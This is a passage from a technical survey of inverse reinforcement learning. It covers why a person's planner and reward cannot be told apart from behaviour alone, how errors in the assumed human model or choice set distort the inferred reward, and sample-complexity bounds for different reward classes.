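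A common remedy for an oversized class is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by running the planner on the reward, so its description can't be much shorter than the policy's own. But three degenerate pairs take only a few instructions more than the policy:

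| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Returns the expert's policy regardless of the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for all others |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the expert's action, 0 for all others |

All three explanations are therefore about as short as possible. The reward in the middle row is the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derived for a deterministic expert, and planning with it mostly copies her actions.

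Simplicity also doesn't determine the sign of the reward. Given any pair $(p, r)$, we can negate the reward and have the planner undo the negation, which makes the description only slightly longer. For example, we can explain the walker's behaviour by saying that she likes the park and impatiently pursues what she likes, or that she hates the park and pursues what she hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages that can express the necessary operations briefly. They also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is substantially longer than the degenerate ones. Such a pair must specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures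 also disagree about what counts as irrational, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements. A reasonable pair therefore includes information about the person judging it, which the behaviour doesn't contain.

### Replies to the argument

Much of the argument holds without the conjecture, which is its least secure part. Even if the reasonable pair were as short as any other, its negation would be nearly as short.

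A stronger objection is that nearly equal lengths don't imply nearly equal probabilities. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. In a language where "maximise" has a much shorter code than "minimise", the prior could favour the walker who likes the park. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could even give the reasonable pair the shortest code. But both pairs predict the same behaviour, so the preference would come entirely from the observer's choice of language, which would build the missing assumption into the prior.

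Armstrong and Mindermann argue that IRL needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions, and a few weak ones may be enough to learn the rest from data. Fixing the planner completely is a very strong assumption. Estimating the walker's discount factor requires only the weaker assumption that she discounts by a constant factor and tends to choose what she values more, which excludes the walker who pursues what she hates.

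Even this milder assumption involves a judgement about values, because the walker's choices are the same whether her impatience is a mistake or she really does care less about later pleasures. A robot should take her to the park in the first case, but respect her choice of the café in the second.

### Which errors in the planner are harmless

In practice the assumed planner is neither exactly right nor completely free. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert who follows a planner $g$ while the observer assumes $f$. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward $\hat r$ with $f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. They ask when $\hat r$ is certain to have the same optimal policies as $r^*$, and when it is certain to rank all policies in the same order:

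| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong entropy weight only |

The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly robust to errors about how the expert chooses. A person who takes the best action 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random isn't a Boltzmann chooser, but the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies. The guarantee doesn't cover the walker with $\gamma = 0.7$, because she usually makes the worse choice when her options are evaluated with $\gamma = 0.95$.

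None of the three planners tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, except in the trivial case where actions don't affect the next state. This first analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish small errors from large ones. At the time, Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct values to lead to similar optimal policies.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced equivalence with a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. They then scale what remains to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and values near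 0.5 mean they are nearly unrelated. The distance also bounds the worst loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, relative to the range of possible returns.

With this distance, they characterise the errors that the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy planners can tolerate. Let $f(r)$ be the behaviour the assumed model predicts for a reward $r$, and $g(r)$ the expert's actual behaviour. The inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one exactly when $g(r) = f(t(r))$ for some map $t$ that moves no reward by more than $\epsilon$. The expert must therefore behave as the assumed model predicts for a reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

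Many small errors don't have this form. Skalse and Abate prove that if the planner is continuous, as both of these are, and the class contains every reward of some fixed size, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the inferred reward by a distance close to 1. For example, a person who values one option 0.02 more than another chooses it 50.5% of the time when $\beta = 1$. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.5%, the observer infers the opposite preference. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't exclude such cases, because a reward can have a large potential-shaping component and only a tiny real preference.

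They also prove that, over the unrestricted class, any error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a reward error of at least 0.5. Suppose a detour gives a bonus of 950 at once and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. For a person with $\gamma = 0.95$, the two cancel, so she behaves the same way whether or not her reward function includes them. With $\gamma = 0.94$, the detour has a net value of 10, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. An observer who sees only her behaviour has to infer the same reward function with or without the bonus and penalty. When evaluated with $\gamma = 0.94$, that inferred function can be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases.

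### When the reward error stays bounded

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they also begin with a bad worst case. They measure the planner's error by KL divergence and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the fitted parameters $\tilde\theta$.

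Hong and colleagues' negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed planner and any finite dataset, they construct a true planner that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state and for every reward. The recorded actions are the true planner's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest value possible within the class. The construction sharply raises the probability density in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, but only when the reward parameters take their true values. Hong and colleagues regard this as an unlikely accident. The intervals contain very little total probability, so most actions in a new recording of the same person would fall outside them.

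Their positive theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some $c > 0$. It also requires the true parameters to be identifiable. The expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right],$$

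where $\pi^*$ is the expert's actual policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average on the right is over the states that the expert visits.

With unlimited data, the bound follows because the fit $\tilde\theta$ minimises the divergence from the expert's behaviour, and strong concavity means that moving from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta^*$ raises this divergence by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$. Since a divergence can't be negative, the increase is at most the divergence at $\theta^*$. The bound leaves out ordinary estimation error because Hong and colleagues define $\theta^*$ as the best fit of the true model to the same dataset.

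For the walker, $c$ is about 0.097 when the park's reward lies between 0 and 3. If her discount factor is 0.94, the bound on the squared error is 0.021 and the actual error is 0.020. If it is 0.7, the bound is 6.0 and the actual error is 4.1. A better model of her impatience therefore gives a better estimate of her reward, but a badly wrong model can still reverse her inferred preference while the error stays within the bound.

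Strong concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter increases, it never becomes more attractive again with further increases. Hong and colleagues give a small grid world that violates this condition, where going up is the best move if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also derive bounds for particular biases. For short-sightedness, the divergence between the policies is at most

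$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500 natural-log units. The formula shows how the error can scale, but it is far too loose to certify a particular estimate.

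The experiments provide better evidence that typical errors are moderate. Hong and colleagues simulated agents in three grid worlds with a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, when the simulated players misjudged their engine power or hadn't finished learning.

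In the test with human data, 10 people played a version of the game with discrete actions. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then mixed it with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions to create assumed planners of increasing accuracy. The reward error fell as the assumed planner approached the human one. This is encouraging, but the intermediate planners were artificial mixtures, and real models of people may be wrong in other ways. All of these experiments also reduced the unknown reward to a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad.

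### Whether the results conflict

The theorems are compatible because they use different distances and apply to different reward classes. Weights of 0.02 and −0.02 on the same feature have a squared distance of only 0.0016, but their STARC distance is 1 because they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate argue that squared distance is a poor measure for this reason, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. Squared distance is still informative when the scale of the reward matters, since confusing two nearly worthless options usually does little harm.

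The size of the reward class matters more in practice. Potential shaping changes the entries of a full reward table without changing behaviour. The likelihood is therefore flat in those directions and can't be strongly concave, so Hong's bound doesn't cover such a table. Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors relies on a class large enough to include rewards like the 950 bonus with its delayed cost. They point out that the problem can disappear in a restricted class. For example, if only one transition can carry a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

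A designer whose reward function has a few well-identified weights has some reason to expect small modelling errors to do limited damage. No comparable guarantee exists for a reward table, and a large neural network may have the same problem. But restricting the class of rewards helps only if the class still contains the expert's reward.

Skalse and Abate's results also concern the worst case over rewards, so a single contrived reward is enough to rule out a guarantee. They show that inference isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but not how often it fails for the rewards people actually have. Hong's experiments address that question only for one-parameter classes.

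### Options the person didn't consider

An observer can correctly model how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because their flashy packaging makes them the only ones she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

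The error can be large even if she sometimes sees both packs. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the cheap pack is worth 2 more to her than the expensive one, so she buys it 88% of the time when she notices it. If she notices it on only 20% of visits, she buys it on 18% of visits. A robot that assumes she always compares both packs infers that the expensive one is worth 1.5 more to her.

Freedman and colleagues sort errors about a person's options by how her real options overlap with the assumed ones, and by whether the best option was available to her. If it was available and she would choose the same option from either set, the error can be harmless on average. They prove that the expected regret is zero if swapping the real and assumed sets gives an equally likely situation. For every case where the robot assumes too many options, there is then an equally likely case where it assumes too few, and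 the effects on its performance cancel. However, the robot may still do badly in any one situation. The symmetry is also a strong condition, since real observers may be much more likely to overlook people's limitations than to invent them.

The worst errors about the person's options occurred when the person lacked the best one, and the real and assumed sets each contained options missing from the other. In simulated grid worlds, the regret in these cases could be ten times the maximum for the milder kinds of error. The median regret was zero for every kind, which suggests that most mistakes about the options didn't change the robot's behaviour.

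A realistic bias can still cause serious errors in the inferred reward. In another grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the place where a route should end. Her best available route was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. Her choice was among the options the robot had assumed she had, so the robot could not detect its mistake. If a person chooses something outside those options, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and switch to a safe default.

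### Data about the planner

The most direct way to learn how someone plans is to watch her pursue a known reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on a dataset of tasks that pairs recorded behaviour with rewards for sampled states. The network learns to predict the reward of any state from the behaviour, without an explicit planner. It can then infer the unknown reward of a new task from a few recordings.

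Some of the simulated demonstrators reached for the mirror image of their goal. If their rewards were unknown, they would be indistinguishable from competent agents with different goals. The training tasks included the true rewards, which resolved this ambiguity over signs, so the network could learn to reverse the error.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred rewards approach the best possible estimates given the behaviour. The theorem assumes that behaviour in training and in later use comes from the same distribution, instead of making an assumption about rationality. This assumption may fail if people plan differently at home than in a laboratory task with stated rewards.

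In simulated robot tasks, their method learned to pick up and place an object from gestures that only pointed towards the goal. The resulting policies scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means reaching it, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less.

The method required a large dataset of 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with rewards. It scored 0.50 for reaching and only 0.02 for picking and placing when it had 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each and the demonstrators circled around a wrong position. It sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit where labelled states were sparse. The labels came from a simulator, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how well the method works when people's rewards have to be estimated.

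Shah and colleagues (2019) had earlier used known rewards to fit an explicit planner, then searched for the reward that best explained new behaviour under that planner. Schwarzer's direct approach did at least as well in every condition of the grid-world benchmark designed for Shah's method. Shah and colleagues also tried to learn people's biases across similar tasks without known rewards. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

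The methods above treat the planner as fixed over time, but people learn. A walker who visits the café every day for a month and then switches to the park may have changed her tastes or only just discovered the park. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of a person who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than earlier work that treated such a person as noisily optimal or as a greedy learner. The order of the recordings then matters as well as the frequency of each choice.

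Beliefs about the world raise a similar difficulty, since someone may avoid the park only because she wrongly thinks it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can identify an agent's whole model of the world, including its rewards. It derives the set of actions the agent might take in a changed environment, without settling on a single model. If past walks can't show whether the walker dislikes the park or thinks it is closed, a prediction for the day she sees it open has to include both the park and the café.

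## How many demonstrations a reward class needs

Even if the behaviour model is right and the class contains the expert's reward, a finite sample leaves some estimation error. Larger classes generally need more data to reduce it, but published estimates of how much more differ widely. Some grow with the logarithm of the number of features, others with the square of the number of states. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers counted different things as data and as success.

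### What the bounds count

Suppose a commuter's GPS holds 100 trips of 20 turns each. The learner then has 100 expert trajectories, or 2,000 state-action pairs. The pairs contain less information than 2,000 independent observations would, because each turn affects where the commuter makes the next one. Neither count includes queries to the environment, in which the learner picks a state and an action, perhaps in a simulator, and sees which state follows.

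Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count trajectories, as does *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025). *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) counts state-action pairs. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) also counts state-action pairs, but takes them from one long recording. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the number of trajectories by their length, then reduces the product to account for dependence between steps.

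The bounds for reward tables mostly concern the environment. Metelli and colleagues bound the number of queries, while Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of samples needed to estimate the transition probabilities. Both papers' main results treat the expert's policy as known, so neither bounds the number of demonstrations.

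| Work | Data counted | Meaning of success | What the requirement grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Steps, discounted for dependence | Average reward close to the expert's under every reward in the class | Log covering number of the reward class |
| Xu and colleagues | State-action pairs | Return close to the expert's under the true reward | Rademacher complexity of the reward class |
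| Li and colleagues | Trajectories | Return close to the expert's under every reward in the class | Log covering number of the reward class |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Trajectories | Prediction and weights close to the best in the class | Number of features, in the simplest case |
| Belomestny and colleagues | State-action pairs | One standard reward recovered | Log covering number of the policy class |
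| Metelli and colleagues | Queries | The whole feasible set recovered | Actions times states squared |
| Komanduru and Honorio | Transition samples | A reward that makes the expert's policy optimal | States squared, times a logarithm |

### Matching the expert's return

The oldest bounds are for linear rewards with $d$ features. Abbeel and Ng's method needs on the order of $d\log d$ trajectories to come close to the expert's return. Syed and Schapire (2007), who recast the problem as a game, need only on the order of $\log d$. Xu and colleagues give the two requirements as

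$$\frac{d\log d}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log d}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return.

A short calculation shows where the extra $d$ comes from. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total over a trajectory is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average total over $n$ trajectories misses its expectation by more than a fraction $t$ of that maximum with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. To keep all $d$ averages within $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

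$$n \ge \frac{\log(2d/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

Syed and Schapire's weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The error in the return is therefore at most the largest error in any single feature, so $t$ can equal the acceptable error in the return. Abbeel and Ng's method makes the Euclidean distance between the two lists of feature totals small. Keeping that distance within $t$ requires each feature to be accurate to within $t/\sqrt d$, which multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by $d$.

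For an error of a tenth of the maximum return and 95% confidence, the largest-error version needs 265 trajectories with 5 features and 495 with 500. The Euclidean version needs about 1,300 and 248,000. Adding features can therefore require few extra trajectories, provided that the total weight on them stays fixed. If the true weights sum to 10 instead of 1, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many trajectories.

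Both guarantees apply only to return. Neither ensures that the learner recovers the weights, and two policies can earn the same return under every weighting of the features while behaving differently in ways that no feature measures.

### General classes and their covering numbers

Chen and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues all study adversarial imitation. One step of such a method looks for the reward in the class that most favours the expert over the learner, and the next step improves the learner's policy under that reward. At the end, the expert's largest remaining advantage is

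$$d_{\mathcal R}(\pi_E,\pi) = \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\right).$$

The expert's average reward can only be estimated from a sample of demonstrations, and the method uses that same sample to choose the reward function. A valid bound must therefore hold for every reward function in the class at once, which Zhang and colleagues' bound for wide networks does not.

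The covering number makes this possible for infinite classes. Suppose each of $d$ weights lies between −1 and 1, and an accuracy of 0.1 per weight is good enough. Ten values cover the range of one weight, so $10^d$ combinations cover the class. The chance of a large sampling error falls exponentially with the amount of data, so protecting against such an error in any of the $10^d$ combinations multiplies the amount of data needed by only about $\log 10^d$, or $2.3d$. The factor 2.3 grows slowly as the required accuracy becomes finer.

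Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a bound for dependent data. For $n$ trajectories of length $T$, they use an effective sample size of $m = nT/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is roughly the number of steps after which the expert's behaviour has little memory of its past. With 100 recordings of 1,000 steps and $\zeta = 50$, for example, $m$ is 2,000. Up to constants and optimisation error, the learned policy's distance from the expert then exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

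$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal{N}(\mathcal R, 1/\sqrt m)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $\mathcal N(\mathcal R, 1/\sqrt m)$ is the covering number at accuracy $1/\sqrt m$. The proof cuts each trajectory into blocks long enough to be almost independent, and it assumes that the expert's behaviour has settled into a steady state.

For $d$ features, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d\log m/m}$. If the weight matrices have norm at most 1, the bound for a neural network with $D$ layers of width $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w^2D\log m/m}$, up to a further logarithm of the network's dimensions. In both cases, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the parameter count, which is roughly $w^2D$ for the network.

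A small distance $d_{\mathcal R}$ does not always mean that the learner behaves like the expert. Xu and colleagues point out that if the class contains only constant functions, the distance is zero for every policy. Chen and colleagues say the class must be small enough to generalise but diverse enough to tell the learner from the expert. In their experiments on three control tasks, each with 500 expert trajectories, a neural-network reward slightly outperformed a linear combination of fixed random features, but it took longer to converge and its training was less stable. They did not vary the number of trajectories, so the experiments don't test the prediction that larger classes need more demonstrations.

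### Rademacher complexity and the cost of representing the reward

Xu and colleagues measure the class by its Rademacher complexity. They attach a random sign $\sigma_i$ to each recorded pair $z_i$ and ask how well the best function in the class can match the signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal R) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,r(z_i)\right].$$

The signs are random, so a class that matches them well could also fit noise in the demonstrations. With 500 observations, five on each of 100 roads, and rewards between −1 and 1, a class that gives every road the same reward has a complexity of 0.036. A table with a separate reward for each road has a complexity of 0.375 because it can match the majority sign on every road.

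This quantity depends on the recorded data, unlike the covering number above. A table has the maximum complexity of 1 if every observation falls on a different road, and its complexity shrinks as more observations fall on the same roads.

In the bound of Xu and colleagues, the estimation error is twice the complexity on the expert's sample, plus twice the complexity on a sample from the learner, plus

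$$12\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest absolute value of any function in the class. This last term alone is 1.03 for the 500 observations at 95% confidence, when the largest possible distance is 2. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 53,000 pairs. Such bounds are useful for comparing how requirements grow, but rarely for certifying a particular fit.

Their second theorem converts the distance into a loss of return under the true reward $r$:

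$$G(\pi_E)-G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal R}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{policy approximation error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{optimisation error}\big).$$

Some weighted sum of the class's members, plus a constant, must equal $r$, but the class need not contain $r$ itself. The *compatible coefficient* $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal R}$ is the smallest total absolute weight of any such sum. A richer class raises the estimation error but can lower this coefficient.

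Suppose 50 of the 100 roads are unpaved, and the commuter's reward is −1 on each of them and 0 elsewhere. Let the first class contain one function per road, equal to 1 on that road and 0 on the others. Representing her reward takes all 50 unpaved-road functions, each with weight −1, so the coefficient is 50. Adding a single function that equals 1 on every unpaved road and 0 elsewhere reduces the coefficient to 1.

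The Rademacher complexity rises from about 0.010 to 0.018, because the new function covers 250 observations and can match more of their random signs. The product of the coefficient and the complexity still falls from 0.5 to 0.018. Adding a well-chosen function can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations a class needs, even though it makes the class larger. But the designer can't compute the coefficient without knowing the reward.

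The theoretical bound for neural networks is smaller when the network has fewer layers, but Xu and colleagues did not find that removing layers significantly affected performance in practice.

### Variation in returns, and the comparison with cloning

A sharper bound takes account of how much luck affects the return. Li and colleagues scale rewards so that every trajectory's total lies between 0 and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term, their method needs

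$$n \approx \frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)}{\epsilon^2}$$

expert trajectories, where $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class. On this scale the variance is at most 0.25. If it is only 0.01, the leading term is 25 times smaller than in the worst case. If the expert and the environment are both deterministic, the variance is zero and the requirement grows only in proportion to $1/\epsilon$.

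The requirement for behavioural cloning has the same form, but it depends on the size of the policy class instead of the reward class. A small reward class can explain complicated behaviour on a complicated map, so inferring a reward can take fewer demonstrations than cloning. If the class contains only one reward, the reward is already known and no demonstrations are needed.

Cloning has the advantage when a simple, deterministic expert acts in an unpredictable environment. It has to match the expert's actions, and one observation shows what she always does in a given state, so the number of demonstrations it needs to reach error $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon$. Adversarial imitation has to match how often she visits each state. Chance events affect those frequencies, so the number it needs still grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

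Li and colleagues count interactions with the environment separately from demonstrations. Their algorithm uses demonstrations to estimate the reward and interactions to learn the transitions, so the size of the transition model affects only the number of interactions needed. In a simulation of a humanoid robot, four methods received the same 64 demonstrations. Cloning scored 343, two earlier adversarial methods scored 1,614 and 2,014, and the new method scored 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885. A lack of demonstrations alone therefore can't explain the earlier methods' low scores.

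It is still unclear whether the class size must multiply the $1/\epsilon^2$ term. Li and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case, which is a factor of $\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)$ below the upper bound. They note that no lower bound with this factor is known even in the tabular case, and they suspect that closing the gap is difficult.

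### Reward tables

For a table, Metelli and colleagues set the most demanding goal, which is to estimate the entire feasible reward set. They call an estimate accurate to $\epsilon$ if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set whose entries all differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the reverse also holds. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of

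$$\frac{T^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

queries in the worst case. If the transition probabilities don't change over time, $T^3$ becomes $T^2$.

The simplest strategy is to query every state, action and time step equally often, and it matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. More selective querying may help in particular environments, but it can't improve the worst case by more than those factors.

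The requirement grows with $S^2$ because the feasible set contains rewards that assign every possible pattern of values to the next states. To be accurate for all of them, an algorithm must estimate each transition distribution in full. If it only had to be accurate for a reward fixed in advance, it could estimate a single average per action. A 2021 analysis by some of the same researchers used a weaker measure of this kind, and its requirement grew with $SA$.

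The lower-bound proof uses two kinds of hard environment. In one, a single action among many slightly raises the chance of reaching a good state, and the learner has to find that action. In the other, each action slightly shifts the probabilities of many next states, raising some and lowering others in its own pattern. Exponentially many such patterns are possible, which produces the extra factor of $S$.

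These numbers don't include the data needed to learn the expert's policy. For a perfectly optimal expert, the feasible set depends only on which actions she ever takes, because she takes an action only if it is optimal. Rare actions can still be hard to observe. If two roads are equally good and she takes the second 1% of the time, an observer has a 37% chance of never seeing her take it in 100 visits, and would then wrongly allow rewards that penalise it.

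Komanduru and Honorio ask for much less: one state-only reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. They assume *strict separability*, which means that some reward whose absolute entries sum to 1 makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least a margin $b$. If each state is reachable in one step with probability at least $\alpha$, their method succeeds with

$$m \ge \frac{64}{\alpha b^2}\left(\frac{(S-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^2\log\frac{4SA}{\delta}$$

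samples. The requirement grows with $1/b^2$ because errors in the estimated transitions can reverse a narrow preference. As the margin approaches zero, it becomes infinite.

The constants are very large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1/16$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.8 trillion samples for an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, the size that Fu and colleagues used. The formula is useful for showing that $S^2\log(SA)$ is enough for large $S$, but not for planning an experiment.

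In a later paper, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved a lower bound of order $S\log S$ trajectories for identifying a state-only reward with two actions. Metelli and colleagues observe that the proof concerns choosing among a finite set of rewards, so it doesn't bound the amount of data needed to estimate the feasible set. The lower bound also doesn't match the $S^2\log(SA)$ upper bound, which counts a different kind of data.

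Restricting rewards to depend only on the state can make the feasible set change abruptly when the transitions change slightly, so the guarantee from Metelli et al. doesn't extend to this smaller class of rewards. They add that this is a limit of estimating the whole feasible set from estimated transitions, and doesn't mean state-only rewards are unlearnable.

### Recovering a single reward

Another way to handle ambiguity is to pick one reward from the feasible set by a fixed rule. Belomestny and colleagues choose the reward with the smallest mean square on the states and actions that the expert visits. They first estimate the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then take $\beta$ times its logarithm and subtract the part that potential shaping could explain. The subtraction is a projection, so it cannot amplify errors in the logarithm of the policy.

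Their bound has the same two parts as the error of any fit. The squared error in the reward is at most a constant times

$$\beta^2\left[\text{approximation error}+\frac{k\,\tau\log m}{m}\right],$$

where $m$ is the length of the recording, $\tau$ is its mixing time and $k$ measures the size of the policy class through its covering number. The constant grows if the policies in the class can give some actions very low probability. Because the first step is cloning, a small reward class doesn't reduce $k$ unless it also makes the policy class smaller.

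The rate is much slower if one assumes only that the action values are smooth functions of the state. With $q$ state coordinates and smoothness $\nu$, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, the squared error falls as

$$m^{-2\nu/(2\nu+q)}$$

up to logarithms. With $\nu = 2$ and two coordinates, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data. With 20 coordinates, it takes 64 times as much. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no estimator can achieve a better exponent in the worst case, even if it knows the shaping part of the reward. Flexible classes for high-dimensional states therefore need structure beyond smoothness to learn from realistic amounts of data.

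*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets the designer choose the normalisation rule, for example by fixing the reward of doing nothing at zero. Its method estimates the policy by classification and then a value function by regression, and its error bound has a separate term for each step. Comparing policies in the original environment requires only the first step, because the logarithm of the expert's policy, used as a reward, gives the same differences in value between policies as the normalised reward.

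### Linear rewards and effective dimension

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study linear classes, but they go beyond matching the expert's return and bound the error in predicting whole trajectories and the error in the weights. Their bound falls as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for earlier IRL bounds, and it doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

The faster rate comes from the shape of the loss. A linear fit depends on the demonstrations only through their average feature totals, whose sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Near the best weights $\theta^\star$, the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl, so this error shifts the fitted weights by a similar amount. The excess loss grows with the square of that shift, which makes it of order $1/n$. The technical part of the proof shows that the curvature can't change too quickly near $\theta^\star$.

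How much each feature contributes depends on the *effective dimension*,

$$d_\star = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_E\, H_\star^{-1}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_E$ is the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's trajectories, and $H_\star$ is the curvature of the loss at $\theta^\star$. With one feature, $d_\star$ is the variance of its total (noise) divided by the curvature (information). With several features, it is the sum of these ratios over independent directions.

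With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for large enough $n$, the excess divergence satisfies

$$D(\hat r)-D(r^\star)\;\lesssim\;\frac1\beta\left[\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda_\star n^2}\right],$$

where $B$ bounds the feature totals, $\lambda_\star$ is the smallest curvature in any direction, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The reward $r^\star$ is the best in the class, so the bound also covers misspecified problems. The squared error in the weights has the same bound without the factor $1/\beta$, if one measures it in units of curvature. An error in a weight that hardly affects behaviour then counts for little, so this guarantee can hold while such a weight is far from its true value.

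If the problem is well-specified and the transitions are deterministic, the covariance is exactly $\beta$ times the curvature. Each feature then contributes $\beta$ to the effective dimension, so $d_\star = \beta d$ and the excess divergence is of order $d/n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound on the error in the estimated weights in this case. Even if the observer knows the true weights to within a small neighbourhood, every estimator has some weights in that neighbourhood for which its squared error is at least a constant times $\beta d/n$ with probability one half. No algorithm can therefore avoid the dependence on $d$ without further assumptions about the weights.

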